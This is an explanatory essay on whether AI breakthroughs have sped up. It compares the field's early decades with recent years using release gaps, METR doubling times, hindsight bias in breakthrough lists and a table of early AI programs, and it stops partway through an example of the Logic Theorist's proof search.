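# The pace of AI breakthroughs: the early decades compared with recent years

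## The claim, and what a rate of progress means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things that people need intelligence to do, such as diagnosing an illness or holding a conversation. The field is about seventy years old. From the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, many of its researchers wrote human knowledge into programs by hand as "if this, then that" rules, while most of today's systems learn from data. People who follow AI often say that breakthroughs came years apart in the early decades, but that new ideas and new uses now arrive every six to twelve months.

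Most current systems are neural networks. A neural network is a program that passes its input through layers of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between the units (the weights, or parameters) determine the output. Training means adjusting those weights, example by example, until the network makes few errors. A large language model is a very big neural network trained mainly to predict how a text continues; ChatGPT runs on one. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, a history of the field, conjectures that this simple task worked so well because free data for it was plentiful and a machine could do it well only by learning a great deal about the world. Researchers compare systems by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. They call the most capable general models at a given date frontier models.

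### A common view and a dissenting one

The claim is a common view with no single author, and the researchers who come closest to it assert only part of it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that the pace of AI had risen over the past year. His main example, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), was mathematics, where he argued that AI had brought about more advances in October alone than the previous decade had seen. He was judging a single year, with an example from one discipline, and did not compare it with AI's early decades.

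The International AI Safety Report, a survey for policymakers, first appeared in January 2025 as a yearly publication. Its writers soon found a year too long and began publishing updates between editions, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The abstract of the first update describes significant changes "on a timescale of months, sometimes weeks". A change can be significant without being a breakthrough, however, so this supports the claim that significant changes come that often, but not that breakthroughs do.

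Journalists have made stronger claims. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) contrasts a past in which a landmark mathematical conjecture fell "perhaps once a decade" with ten days in November 2026, when AI systems reportedly helped produce a string of major results, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Results this new need more scrutiny than a news article can give them. Even if they all hold up, they are breakthroughs in mathematics, relevant to AI's pace as evidence of what AI systems can do rather than as new ideas about how to build them.

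Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the opposite judgement when the company released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5*, a news report on the release, quotes him as saying, "I think the last two years have been surprisingly slow." The Decoder also reported the remark, in *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. He was promising "extremely significant improvements in the medium term" at the same time, and a company's chief scientist has an obvious interest in making the next model sound bigger than the last. Still, few people were better placed to see what the laboratories had and had not achieved.

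On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) that AI releases were getting faster. GPT-5.5 came a week after Anthropic's latest model, and OpenAI's own previous releases had come in March, December and November. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, conceded to reporters that there were now so many models that it was "probably getting hard to distinguish one from another" (Fortune, 2026). He also described GPT-5.5 as the end of a two-year research effort. A person could honestly call the same period fast, because OpenAI was releasing models every month or two, or slow, because by its own account a single piece of the underlying research took two years.

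Pachocki's April remark should be read alongside a later statement. On 6 September 2026, just after the limited release of OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, he called for "extreme caution" and wrote that he was worried about "a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence". The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* adds that he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily. The two statements are compatible, since in April he was describing the previous two years and predicting faster progress to come.

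### Four premises

Much of the disagreement comes from packing several assertions into one sentence. The common view needs all of these to be true:

1. In AI's early decades, the gaps between breakthroughs were years long.
2. New ideas now arrive every six to twelve months.
3. New uses now arrive every six to twelve months.
4. The events on the two sides of the comparison are of similar size.

Each can be false even if the others are true. The early decades may have produced more breakthroughs than people remember. New products may keep coming from older ideas, without new methods. Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, expects something like this over the next few years. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts a "massive acceleration" in the engineering that surrounds the models, which he thinks will make experiments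 far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

The premise about size is the easiest to overlook and probably affects the comparison most. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* divides the history of AI since the mid-1960s into four periods, each with its own accepted way of giving a machine knowledge: expert systems, which applied hand-written rules; machine learning, which found the rules in data that people had prepared; deep learning, in which many-layered networks took in raw images and text; and the general-purpose models of recent years. That makes three transitions in about sixty years, or one every twenty years. OpenAI's model releases in the winter of 2025–26 came less than two months apart on average. Comparing early transitions between periods with recent product releases would therefore show an enormous speed-up, but the choice of what to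 count would have produced it.

A count of equal-sized events would not show why the rate had risen. A field with ten times the researchers and machines might produce ten times the events without anyone working faster. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) describe the usual story of AI as a long preamble followed by a revolution from about 2012. They suspect that the more interesting question is whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and they doubt that benchmark curves can answer it.

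### Idea, use, performance and adoption

Dating new ideas and new uses requires precise definitions. A new idea is a method or principle that did or explained something no earlier one did, and it dates from the first public paper or working system. A new use is a kind of task that people outside the group that built the system can do with AI for the first time, and it dates from the first public release that lets them do it. Performance is how well systems do a task. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a technology and how fast that share grows.

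The transformer shows how far apart an idea and its use can be. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven co-authors, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced this design for neural networks. A transformer estimates how strongly each item in a sequence depends on every other item. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was wet", the word "it" refers to the road. If "tired" replaces "wet", "it" refers to the chicken. A transformer can pick up this difference from the surrounding words, where earlier methods failed. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design in 2018 and launched GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, in 2020 (Mucci, Finio and Downie, *The history of AI*, 2024). The general public could not hold an open-ended conversation with such a model until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than five years after the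 2017 paper.

Performance then improved while the use stayed the same. In the sentence "the trophy wouldn't fit into the suitcase because it was too small," early versions of ChatGPT took "it" to mean the trophy, while later versions correctly chose the suitcase. Adoption followed a separate timeline, and by April 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to Fortune.

A historian could date the arrival of conversational AI to the transformer in 2017, to ChatGPT in 2022, or to a later year when ChatGPT reached some round number of users. Each choice is defensible, but a list that includes all three counts one invention as three breakthroughs. It also places two of them in the recent years, where the pace of breakthroughs is in dispute.

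### Gaps between events

Ideas and uses are events, and the natural measure of their pace is the gap between one and the next. If *N* events fall in a period of length *T*, the rate is *N*/*T* and the mean gap is *T*/*N*. Six breakthroughs in thirty years is a rate of 0.2 a year, with a mean gap of five years, while six in three years is a rate of two a year, with a mean gap of six months. The common view puts the present gap at six to twelve months, which is a rate of one to two events a year.

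For short lists, it is safer to average the gaps. OpenAI's four releases from November 2025 to April 2026 have three gaps of about one, three and one months, so the mean is five months divided by three, or roughly seven weeks.

Chance alone also produces short gaps. Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady average of one a year. The probability that a gap lasts longer than *t* years is then e^(−*t*), so about 22% of gaps are shorter than three months and about 14% are longer than two years. The number of breakthroughs in a given period also varies by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected number, so a period expected to contain four will often contain two or six. Several breakthroughs in one autumn are therefore weak evidence that the underlying rate has risen.

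### Doubling times and acceleration

For growing quantities such as performance and adoption, the handier measure is the doubling time, which can be calculated from two measurements. If a quantity grows from *a* to *b* in a time *t*, it has doubled log(*b*/*a*)/log 2 times, and the doubling time is *t* divided by that number. Suppose the best model at one date can complete tasks that take a skilled person 10 minutes, and the best model 14 months later can complete 50-minute tasks. Growth by a factor of five is 2.32 doublings, so the doubling time is 14/2.32, or about six months. The result is sensitive to error. If the later model's true figure was 40 minutes, the doubling time would be seven months.

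Progress accelerates in the strict sense only when its doubling time shrinks. Growth with a constant doubling time can still be very fast, and it feels like acceleration because each doubling adds more than the last. For example, a task length that starts at one hour and doubles every six months reaches sixteen hours after two years. It grows by one hour in the first half-year and by eight in the last, but it doubles in both. Two measurements cannot show whether the doubling time is shrinking. Growth from one hour to eight in eighteen months could consist of three six-month doublings, or of doublings that took nine, six and three months. Only measurements in between can distinguish these cases.

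METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compiles real figures of this kind for the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, read approximate doubling times for three periods from METR's data; the other two columns follow by arithmetic.

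| Period | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 210 days | 1.7 | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 2.0 | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 2.7 | 6.5-fold |

The doubling time fell, so progress accelerated on this measure. Greenblatt put the acceleration at around 50%, based on the number of doublings per year. In the same data, the growth in one year nearly doubled. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump.

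Such differences grow quickly when people project them forward. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends two trends, "irresponsibly" by its own description: a doubling of time horizons every seven months since 2019, and one every four months since 2024. AI systems would be able to do a month of a software engineer's work, or 167 hours, by the end of 2027 at the faster rate and by the end of 2029 at the slower one.

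Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for acceleration, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI's contribution rather than, say, more computing power. For example, if the shortest earlier doubling time was eight months, it would have to fall to four. Greenblatt's figures for 2025 would not meet the threshold, since a fall from 210 days to 135 is a speedup by a factor of about 1.6, and the factor would be even smaller if measured against the fastest earlier rate. Cotra, who works at METR, believes that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November 2026.

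Acceleration does not have to continue indefinitely, either. Megan Kinniment, a METR researcher interviewed in IEEE Spectrum's *Large Language Models Are Improving Exponentially*, thinks it could be intense enough to make AI harder to control without leading to "massively explosive growth". For example, if the doubling time drops from seven months to four and then stays at four, the growth rate rises once and then remains constant.

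The gaps between new uses can also shrink while the doubling time stays constant. Suppose the task length starts at one hour and doubles every six months, and each additional hour makes a new use possible. The two-hour use arrives after six months, the three-hour use three and a half months later, and the four-hour use two and a half months after that. If each new use instead required a doubling of the task length, one would arrive every six months.

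## What counts as a breakthrough, and how hindsight distorts the count

Anyone counting breakthroughs has to decide what qualifies as one. An achievement may qualify because nobody had done it before (novelty), because systems suddenly became much better at some task (performance gain), because a lot of later work built on it (influence), or because experts didn't expect it (surprise).

A well-read researcher can judge a paper's novelty the day it appears, and performance gains and surprise usually show soon afterwards, but influence can take decades to show. Lists of old breakthroughs therefore tend to be based on influence, while lists of recent ones tend to be based on novelty, performance gains and surprise. This makes the two hard to compare, even when every date is correct.

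### Four dates for backpropagation

Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, has at least four defensible dates: 1970, 1974, 1986 and 2012.

A network's error on an example is a single number. To reduce it, the trainer needs to know how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The trainer could nudge one weight at a time and rerun the network, but NETtalk, a well-known network of the mid-1980s, had 18,629 weights and would have needed 18,629 extra runs for every correction. Backpropagation calculates the effect of every weight in one backward pass. It starts from the error and uses the chain rule of calculus to multiply rates of change from layer to layer. If the error rises by 2 for each unit of some intermediate value, and that value rises by 3 for each unit of a weight, the error rises by 6 for each unit of the weight. The trainer then moves each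 weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

The mathematics of backpropagation is older than its use in AI. Liu argues in *Backstory of backpropagation* that control theorists of the 1950s already had the adjoint method, which needed only a slight generalisation to become backpropagation. Cai and Yuan (2020), in *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, place the basic derivations in the early 1960s and the first computer implementations as early as 1970. That year Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the method in his master's thesis on how rounding errors build up in long chains of calculations. The thesis was in Finnish, and according to Liu practically nobody cited it before the 2010s.

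Paul Werbos connected backpropagation to neural networks. *Who invented backpropagation?* credits him with a preliminary discussion in 1974 and the first real application in 1981, while Liu believes Werbos had the algorithm in 1971 and struggled for a decade to publish it. The University of Washington's *History of Neural Networks Research*, a timeline for students, starts its account of backpropagation in 1974 and leaves out the 1970 work.

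The psychologist David Rumelhart reinvented the method in 1982 without knowing of Werbos's work. In 1986 he, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in *Nature*. Many people had found the method independently, as a University of Houston account notes, but these three demonstrated its power, and nobody needed to invent it again after their paper. Liu describes Linnainmaa as having "priority but no paternity" and Rumelhart as the reverse. The last date, 2012, is when a large network trained by backpropagation won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin and much of the field turned to deep learning.

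The backpropagation breakthrough dates to 1970 if judged by novelty, or 1974 if the novelty lies in applying the method to neural networks, and to 1986 if judged by influence. A historian who looks for the largest gain in performance would probably choose 2012. Surprise gives no clear date, because the experts disagreed. Bernard Widrow, who spent years in the 1960s trying to train networks with two layers, later called backpropagation "almost miraculous". Hinton told Rumelhart in 1982 that it would not work, and preferred a rival design called the Boltzmann machine. When he returned to backpropagation after more than a year of disappointing results, he asked his research group for volunteers to program it, and none of the ten students agreed. Neural network researchers polled in 1983 might well have left backpropagation off a list of breakthroughs.

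The date assigned to backpropagation affects any comparison of AI's early decades with recent years. If the early decades run from 1950 to 1980 and the recent period starts in 2012, dating it to 1970 or 1974 puts it in the early decades, dating it to 2012 puts it in the recent period, and dating it to 1986 leaves it out of both. When the lists are short, one event noticeably changes the average time per breakthrough. Suppose a historian has six other breakthroughs for 1950 to 1980 and three others for 2012 to 2022. Adding backpropagation to the early list reduces the average from 5 years to 4.3, and adding it to the recent list reduces the average from 3.3 years to 2.5.

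### How the bar sets the pace

How big an event must be to make the list matters even more, because different thresholds could give very different gaps for the same field in the same years. Suppose a strict historian recognises three AI breakthroughs, the first in 2012 and the last in 2022. The two gaps between them average five years. If another historian recognises four from 2012 to 2024, the average gap is four years. A list of notable models gives a gap of weeks. Three companies releasing models as often as OpenAI did in the winter of 2025–26 would together produce a new one about every two weeks.

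Suppose that for every event above a certain size there are ten above a tenth of that size. Lowering the threshold for a breakthrough by a factor of ten then cuts the mean gap from, say, five years to six months, although nothing in the field has changed. That is roughly the difference between breakthroughs "years apart" and breakthroughs "every six to twelve months". The factor of ten is only an illustration, but small advances outnumber large ones in any field. A writer who takes the early decades from a history book and recent years from the news is very likely to lower the threshold, because a history book has room for a few events per decade and a news site has to publish several a week.

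### Gaps that shrink towards zero

A list of breakthroughs can show shrinking gaps even when its writer tries to apply the same standard throughout. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that each major breakthrough in computing had come roughly twice as fast as the one before. Wilhelm Schickard built the first mechanical calculator in 1623, and Charles Babbage conceived the program-controlled computer about two centuries later. About a century after that, between 1931 and 1941, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing laid the foundations of computer science and Konrad Zuse built working machines. Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web half a century later, in 1990.

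If the gaps kept halving, the next breakthrough would come after 25 years, in 2015, and the one after that 12.5 years later. The gaps would add up to 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50 years, so infinitely many breakthroughs would arrive by 2040. Schmidhuber then extended the pattern to all of modern human history, measured in 80-year lifetimes. Agriculture falls about 128 lifetimes before 2040, writing about 64, and the first commercial computers about one.

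His computing list shows how much a high bar for breakthroughs can leave out. He judged that the fifty years between Zuse's machines and the Web had arguably brought only "predictable, incremental progress". Those years include AI's first three decades and three of the four dates given for backpropagation. The forecast for 2015 is hard to check because a generous reader could count the success of deep learning in 2012, while a stricter one could count nothing before ChatGPT in 2022.

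Schmidhuber himself raised the best objection to his pattern. A historian in 1525 might have noticed that European book printing began around 1444, that Columbus reached America 48 years later, and that the Reformation followed 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the series would end in 1540, 96 years after it began. Nothing of the kind happened that year, and people have since forgotten most of the other events that a historian of the time would have thought important. Schmidhuber also wrote that he was born in 1963 and did not expect to live long past 2040, which gave him a motive for finding a pattern that ended within his lifetime.

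He suggested that the pattern might come from memory. Perhaps people and their history books give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past. The period from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much space as the period from four to eight, although it is half as long. Events would then seem to crowd towards the present no matter when the historian lived. He also proposed a similar rule, in which the memory available for events older than *n* years is proportional to 1/*n*.

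### Kurzweil's lists and Modis's criticism

The inventor Ray Kurzweil presented a better-known version of the pattern in The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He plotted how long ago major events in biology and technology happened against the time until the next event. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten, and the points lie close to a straight line. The gaps run from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the Web. Kurzweil argued that the line did not depend on his choice of events, because fifteen lists from different sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, gave the same result.

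Theodore Modis, the physicist who had collected the lists, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that they were far from independent. One source had given him events without dates, and he had added the dates himself. Another list consisted of his own guesses. Both leaned heavily on the other lists. One set of events came from a homework assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list gave dates for the whole span from the Big Bang to the present. Kurzweil had also counted Modis's average of thirteen lists as a source, so the same evidence appeared twice.

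The criticism weakens Kurzweil's claim of independent support, but better sourcing alone would not fix the problem. Fifteen authors who never met could still share a bias if they all lived at about the same time, an objection Schmidhuber also made to Kurzweil.

Kurzweil's chart also stopped about thirty years before he published it. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), a blog post by a reader who otherwise found Kurzweil's case convincing, extended the line to the month it was posted and found that major inventions should by then have been about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend the line on such a chart, which shows only that things accelerated in the past. He is right that the line can't be extended, but the reason it can't also undermines the chart as evidence. If each gap is a fixed fraction of the time before the present, the gaps must shrink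 to zero at the present, whenever that is, so the same line in a book from 1525 would have reached zero in 1525.

Modis's own data show this. He sorted 302 milestones into 28 clusters, and *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) lists the clusters with their ages, measured back from 2000. The table gives the last eight, and its two right-hand columns are calculated from his figures.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
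|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Democracy, city states | 2,437 | 997 | 41% |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 63% |
| Printing press, scientific method | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Industrial revolution | 223 | 123 | 55% |
| Modern physics, radio, aeroplane | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | – | – |

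From the wheel to modern physics, the gap shrinks about fiftyfold, from 2,470 years to 50, but it always remains between 41% and 63% of the time before the present. A list maker who halved the remaining time at each step would get 50% every time. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, a 2006 blog post by deepfreeze9, explains how this pattern can arise. Someone who wants to fit a very long history onto one page and include recent events will naturally use a timeline whose evenly spaced marks stand for 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago, and spread the events evenly along it. Those events have ages in a constant ratio, so each gap is a constant fraction of the age. The blogger tested this on all of Modis's data and found that a straight line accounted for about 70% of the variation in the gaps. That figure is weak evidence because the data run from billions of years to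 five, so the few oldest events largely determine the fit, and the table is better evidence for recent history.

The last gap in the table also depends on where the bar is set. Modis's list has no new milestone for 45 years, because he merged DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy into one and then counted nothing until the Internet and the human genome. Kurzweil used Modis's data, but in the same chapter he also gave his own list, which includes the personal computer and, fourteen years later, the Web.

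Modis hoped to forecast change from the spacing of milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all his milestones were equally important, so a shorter gap automatically meant more change. An exponential curve through the results put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022. Modis preferred an S-shaped curve, in which growth slows as it nears a ceiling. That curve put the next milestone in 2033. The exponential forecast failed, and the S-curve forecast also looks doubtful, since many people would already consider today's general-purpose AI as important as the Internet.

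At the end of the paper he conceded that there might have been no acceleration. Somebody had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was. He thought the fading of distant events from collective memory would be enough to produce his pattern.

### How forgetting imitates acceleration

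The effect is easy to derive. Suppose that events arrive at a constant rate of 5 a year, and that the chance of an event still being on people's lists after *t* years is 1/*t*, for *t* of one year or more. This is close to the second of Schmidhuber's memory rules. Events from *t* years ago then appear on the list at a rate of

5 × 1/*t* = 5/*t* a year,

and the average gap between them is the inverse, *t*/5 years. For events 60 years old, the listed gap is 12 years. For events 5 years old, it is one year. The true gap was about ten weeks throughout.

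The expected number of listed events between the ages *a* and *b* is the sum of these rates over the period, or 5 × ln(*b*/*a*), where ln is the natural logarithm. For a list made in 2026, the years from 1950 to 1980 are 46 to 76 years in the past, so the list will contain about 5 × ln(76/46) = 2.5 of the 150 events that occurred then. It will contain about 5 × ln(11/1) = 12 of the 50 events from the ten years that ended one year before the list was made. Listed breakthroughs are therefore about 12 years apart in the early decades and ten months apart recently, which matches the common view of AI, even though the pace of this hypothetical field never changed.

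Each doubling of age adds the same number of events to the list, 5 × ln 2, or about 3.5. The list therefore has as many events from 5 to 10 years ago as from 40 to 80 years ago, which fits Schmidhuber's idea that people give equal memory to ever longer stretches of the past.

None of this shows that the real rate was steady. A list shows only the product of two quantities, the rate at which events occurred and the share of them that people remember. The same list would result if people forgot nothing and the true rate rose from one event every 12 years to one a year, or if the true rate rose by a factor of about 3.5 and forgetting accounted for the rest. deepfreeze9 himself suspected that most of the acceleration in recorded history came from population growth, since more people make more discoveries. Separating the two quantities requires evidence from outside the list.

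A second list, compiled at a different date, would provide outside evidence of whether the acceleration is real. The Kurzweil–Modis series resembles what *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes as a hyperbolic curve, on which the rate becomes infinite at a particular date. Historians writing centuries apart should find roughly the same date if the acceleration is real, but later historians should find later dates if it comes from memory. Schmidhuber's example from 1525, with its limit in 1540, suggests that the date moves, but he constructed it to make a point, so it can't replace a real list from the time.

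People forget some events over time, but they recognise the importance of others only late. Linnainmaa's thesis was hardly cited for about forty years, and a list of breakthroughs from 1980 would almost certainly have left it out. Some ideas published since 2020 may also be recognised late. A list that selects events by influence will therefore miss recent ideas, while one that selects them by surprise or publicity will include too many.

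### Lists at equal distance

One remedy is to compare lists that people made equally long after the events. For example, a list from 1970 covering 1960 to 1965 could be compared with a list from 2026 covering 2016 to 2021. Both cover events 5 to 10 years old, so if people forget at the same rate in both periods, each list will lose the same share of events to forgetting. Surveys of AI from the time can serve as the lists for the early decades.

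Two lists of breakthroughs may not apply the same standard, even if each was written the same number of years after the period it covers. AI was a small field in 1970, and an advance that looked large to its few researchers might not make a list today. The lists should also come from the same kind of writer, such as researchers addressing other researchers, because journalists and specialists choose differently.

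Chance also makes the lists hard to compare. With the numbers above, each list would contain about 3.5 events if the rate had stayed the same. If the real rate had doubled, the recent list would contain about 7. The difference of 3.5 is only slightly larger than its standard deviation, the square root of 3.5 + 7, or about 3.2. Comparing two such short lists could easily fail to show a doubling, or show one that never happened. Longer periods or a lower threshold for inclusion would help, as long as both lists use the same period length and threshold.

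### Comparing discoveries in pairs

The other remedy is to show experts two discoveries at a time, without dates, and ask which is more important. Somebody else has already chosen the discoveries, so the experts don't have to remember the whole of history. Their answers show whether breakthroughs from different periods are of similar size, as people commonly assume about AI.

Patrick Collison, a technology entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, ran such a survey for a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*. They asked physicists, chemists and life scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields, a design that an article in UnHerd likens to a round-robin tournament. In an example from Clancy's *Science is getting harder*, a physicist might have to choose between giant magnetoresistance (2007 prize) and the Compton effect (1927 prize). The sceptical blog Nanopolitan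 (2018) quotes another question, which describes the neutron as the particle that makes up roughly half of ordinary matter and does not mention when it was discovered.

From the answers, Collison and Nielsen estimated the probability that scientists would rate a discovery from one decade above a discovery from another. If all decades were equal, every probability would be 50%. In physics, the decades from the 1910s to the 1930s, when physicists developed quantum mechanics, scored highest, and later decades generally scored lower. *Science is getting harder* reports a different pattern in chemistry and medicine, where the second half of the twentieth century scored higher than the first, with no clear trend within the second half.

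The results differ between fields, so a general bias towards old or new discoveries cannot explain the whole pattern. If scientists simply favoured old discoveries because they had learned about them as students, or new ones because they were fresh in memory, the results should lean the same way in every field. Physicists may still have a bias of their own, since quantum mechanics is the foundation of so much of what they learn and do.

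The survey was only partly blind. The question about the neutron gave no date, but most physicists know roughly when James Chadwick discovered it. More seriously, the survey covers only prize-winning work. Each Nobel committee awards at most one prize a year in its field, so if the number of important discoveries in physics doubled, the survey would not register the change. It measures the typical importance of the discoveries that win, but not how often discoveries of that importance occur.

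Nobel prizes also come late. Collison and Nielsen stopped their graph at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had yet won a prize, according to Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), which reproduces part of their article. They thought the scarcity itself suggested a decline. Another explanation, mentioned in UnHerd, is that the committees prefer to wait and see how a discovery turns out. According to Clancy, about 90% of awards before the 1970s went to papers from the previous twenty years, but by 2015 the share was closer to 50%. Longer waits would produce these figures even if recent discoveries were as good as earlier ones.

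A survey could describe backpropagation and the transformer in a sentence each, without names or dates, and ask AI researchers which had contributed more. It could be run without waiting for a prize committee. But most researchers would recognise both from the descriptions, and many have worked with transformers for their whole careers, so the results would be biased towards the transformer.

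## New ideas and new uses from 1950 to 1980

John McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence" for a workshop that he and three colleagues organised at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought to the workshop the design of a program for proving theorems in logic. Histories of AI usually list this program first. The table gives fifteen new ideas that such histories commonly name, each with the year of its first public paper or working system.

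| Year | Idea | What was new | Years since previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Logic Theorist (Newell, Shaw, Simon) | Finding proofs by selective search | – |
| 1957 | General Problem Solver (Newell, Shaw, Simon) | One method of goals and subgoals for many kinds of problem | 1 |
| 1957 | Perceptron (Rosenblatt) | A network that corrects its weights after errors | 0 |
| 1958 | Lisp (McCarthy) | A programming language of functions on lists of symbols | 1 |
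| 1959 | Checkers learning (Samuel) | Better judgement of positions through self-play | 1 |
| 1961 | SAINT (Slagle) | Symbolic solution of calculus problems | 2 |
| 1964 | STUDENT (Bobrow) | Solving algebra problems stated in English | 3 |
| 1965 | DENDRAL (Feigenbaum, Lederberg and others) | Specialists' knowledge as the main source of a program's power | 1 |
| 1966 | ELIZA (Weizenbaum) | Conversation by rearranging the user's own phrases | 1 |
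| 1968 | A* search (Hart, Nilsson, Raphael) | Guided search that still guarantees the shortest path | 2 |
| 1969 | Shakey (Stanford Research Institute) | A robot that plans its actions from what its camera shows | 1 |
| 1971 | SHRDLU (Winograd) | Obeying and discussing English commands about a simulated table of blocks | 2 |
| 1972 | Prolog (Colmerauer, Roussel) | Programs written as statements in logic | 1 |
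| 1973 | MYCIN (Shortliffe) | Medical advice from rules with degrees of certainty | 1 |
| 1974 | Frames (Minsky) | Knowledge stored as typical situations with slots to fill | 1 |

Several of these dates can be disputed. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, Newell and Simon first described the Logic Theorist on 15 June 1956 in *The Logic Theory Machine*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. The report specifies the program on paper, and Cliff Shaw later got it running on RAND's computer. UMBC ebiquity's *Allen Newell* dates the General Problem Solver to 1957, but Middlesex University's *The General Problem Solver* summarises a report on it from 1959. According to samin's *Machines That Play (Checkers)*, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program that learned by 1955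 and showed it on television in 1956, but he published the details in 1959. Work on DENDRAL began in 1965, and papers on the working program followed two or three years later. Lisp was only partly new. Its core technique was list processing, and the Turing Award citation that accompanies the lecture by Newell and Simon (1976) calls them "apparently the inventors of list processing".

These doubts hardly affect the average gap, which depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of entries. Fourteen gaps over eighteen years average about fifteen months each. The longest gap is the three years between SAINT and STUDENT. Dating Samuel's program to 1956 would create a second three-year gap, between Lisp and SAINT.

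By this standard, the first premise of the common view, that early breakthroughs came years apart, is wrong for most of the period. From 1956 to 1959 the mean gap was nine months, within the six to twelve months that people claim for today. The empty years at either end give the premise some support, since the table has only fifteen entries for three decades, or one every two years. But the table omits some work from those years. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, credits Claude Shannon's 1950 chess paper with the general method of looking ahead, and likens his own basic program to one that Christopher Strachey described in 1952. The table also omits the 1970 and 1974 versions of backpropagation.

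Surveys from the time make the early years look even busier. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (January 1961), Minsky reviewed the field and praised programs that few histories now mention, such as Doyle's recogniser of printed characters, which coped with changes in size and position. He recalled in a later interview that the survey's 300 references had made the field look "pretty serious". Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman's anthology *Computers and Thought* (1963) includes at least four more candidates from 1959 to 1961: a geometry prover, a model of human memorising, a program that answered English questions about baseball results, and a pattern recogniser that devised its own features. Adding those four gives ten entries from 1956 to 1961, with a mean gap of under seven months.

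An anthology has a lower standard for inclusion than a history written decades later. A historian could also use a higher standard and accept only general methods that other groups could apply to other problems. That would leave perhaps eight entries: the Logic Theorist's search, the perceptron, Lisp, Samuel's learning, DENDRAL, A*, Prolog and frames. The mean gap between them is 2.6 years, and the longest is six years, from 1959 to 1965. The first premise therefore holds only under the higher standard.

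### Searching backwards from a theorem

The Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. A proof is a chain of statements, each of which is an axiom, an earlier theorem or a consequence of statements before it. The rules of logic determine which steps are legal, but not which ones lead anywhere, and the legal chains are far too many to try. The program therefore started from the theorem and looked for something that would be enough to prove it. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, describe four methods, which it tried in order:

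1. Substitution: change the variables in a known theorem until it matches the target.
2. Detachment: to prove B, find a known theorem "A implies B" and make A the new target.
3. Forward chaining: to prove "a implies c", find a known theorem "a implies b" and make "b implies c" the new target.
4. Backward chaining: to prove "a implies c", find a known theorem "b implies c" and make "a implies b" the new target.

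Their example is the theorem "p implies p". Substitution fails because no stored theorem looks similar enough. Detachment finds "p implies (p implies p)", which would prove the theorem if the program could prove p. It can't, since p stands for any statement, true or false. Forward chaining then finds the theorem "p implies (p or p)", so the program only has to prove "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom.

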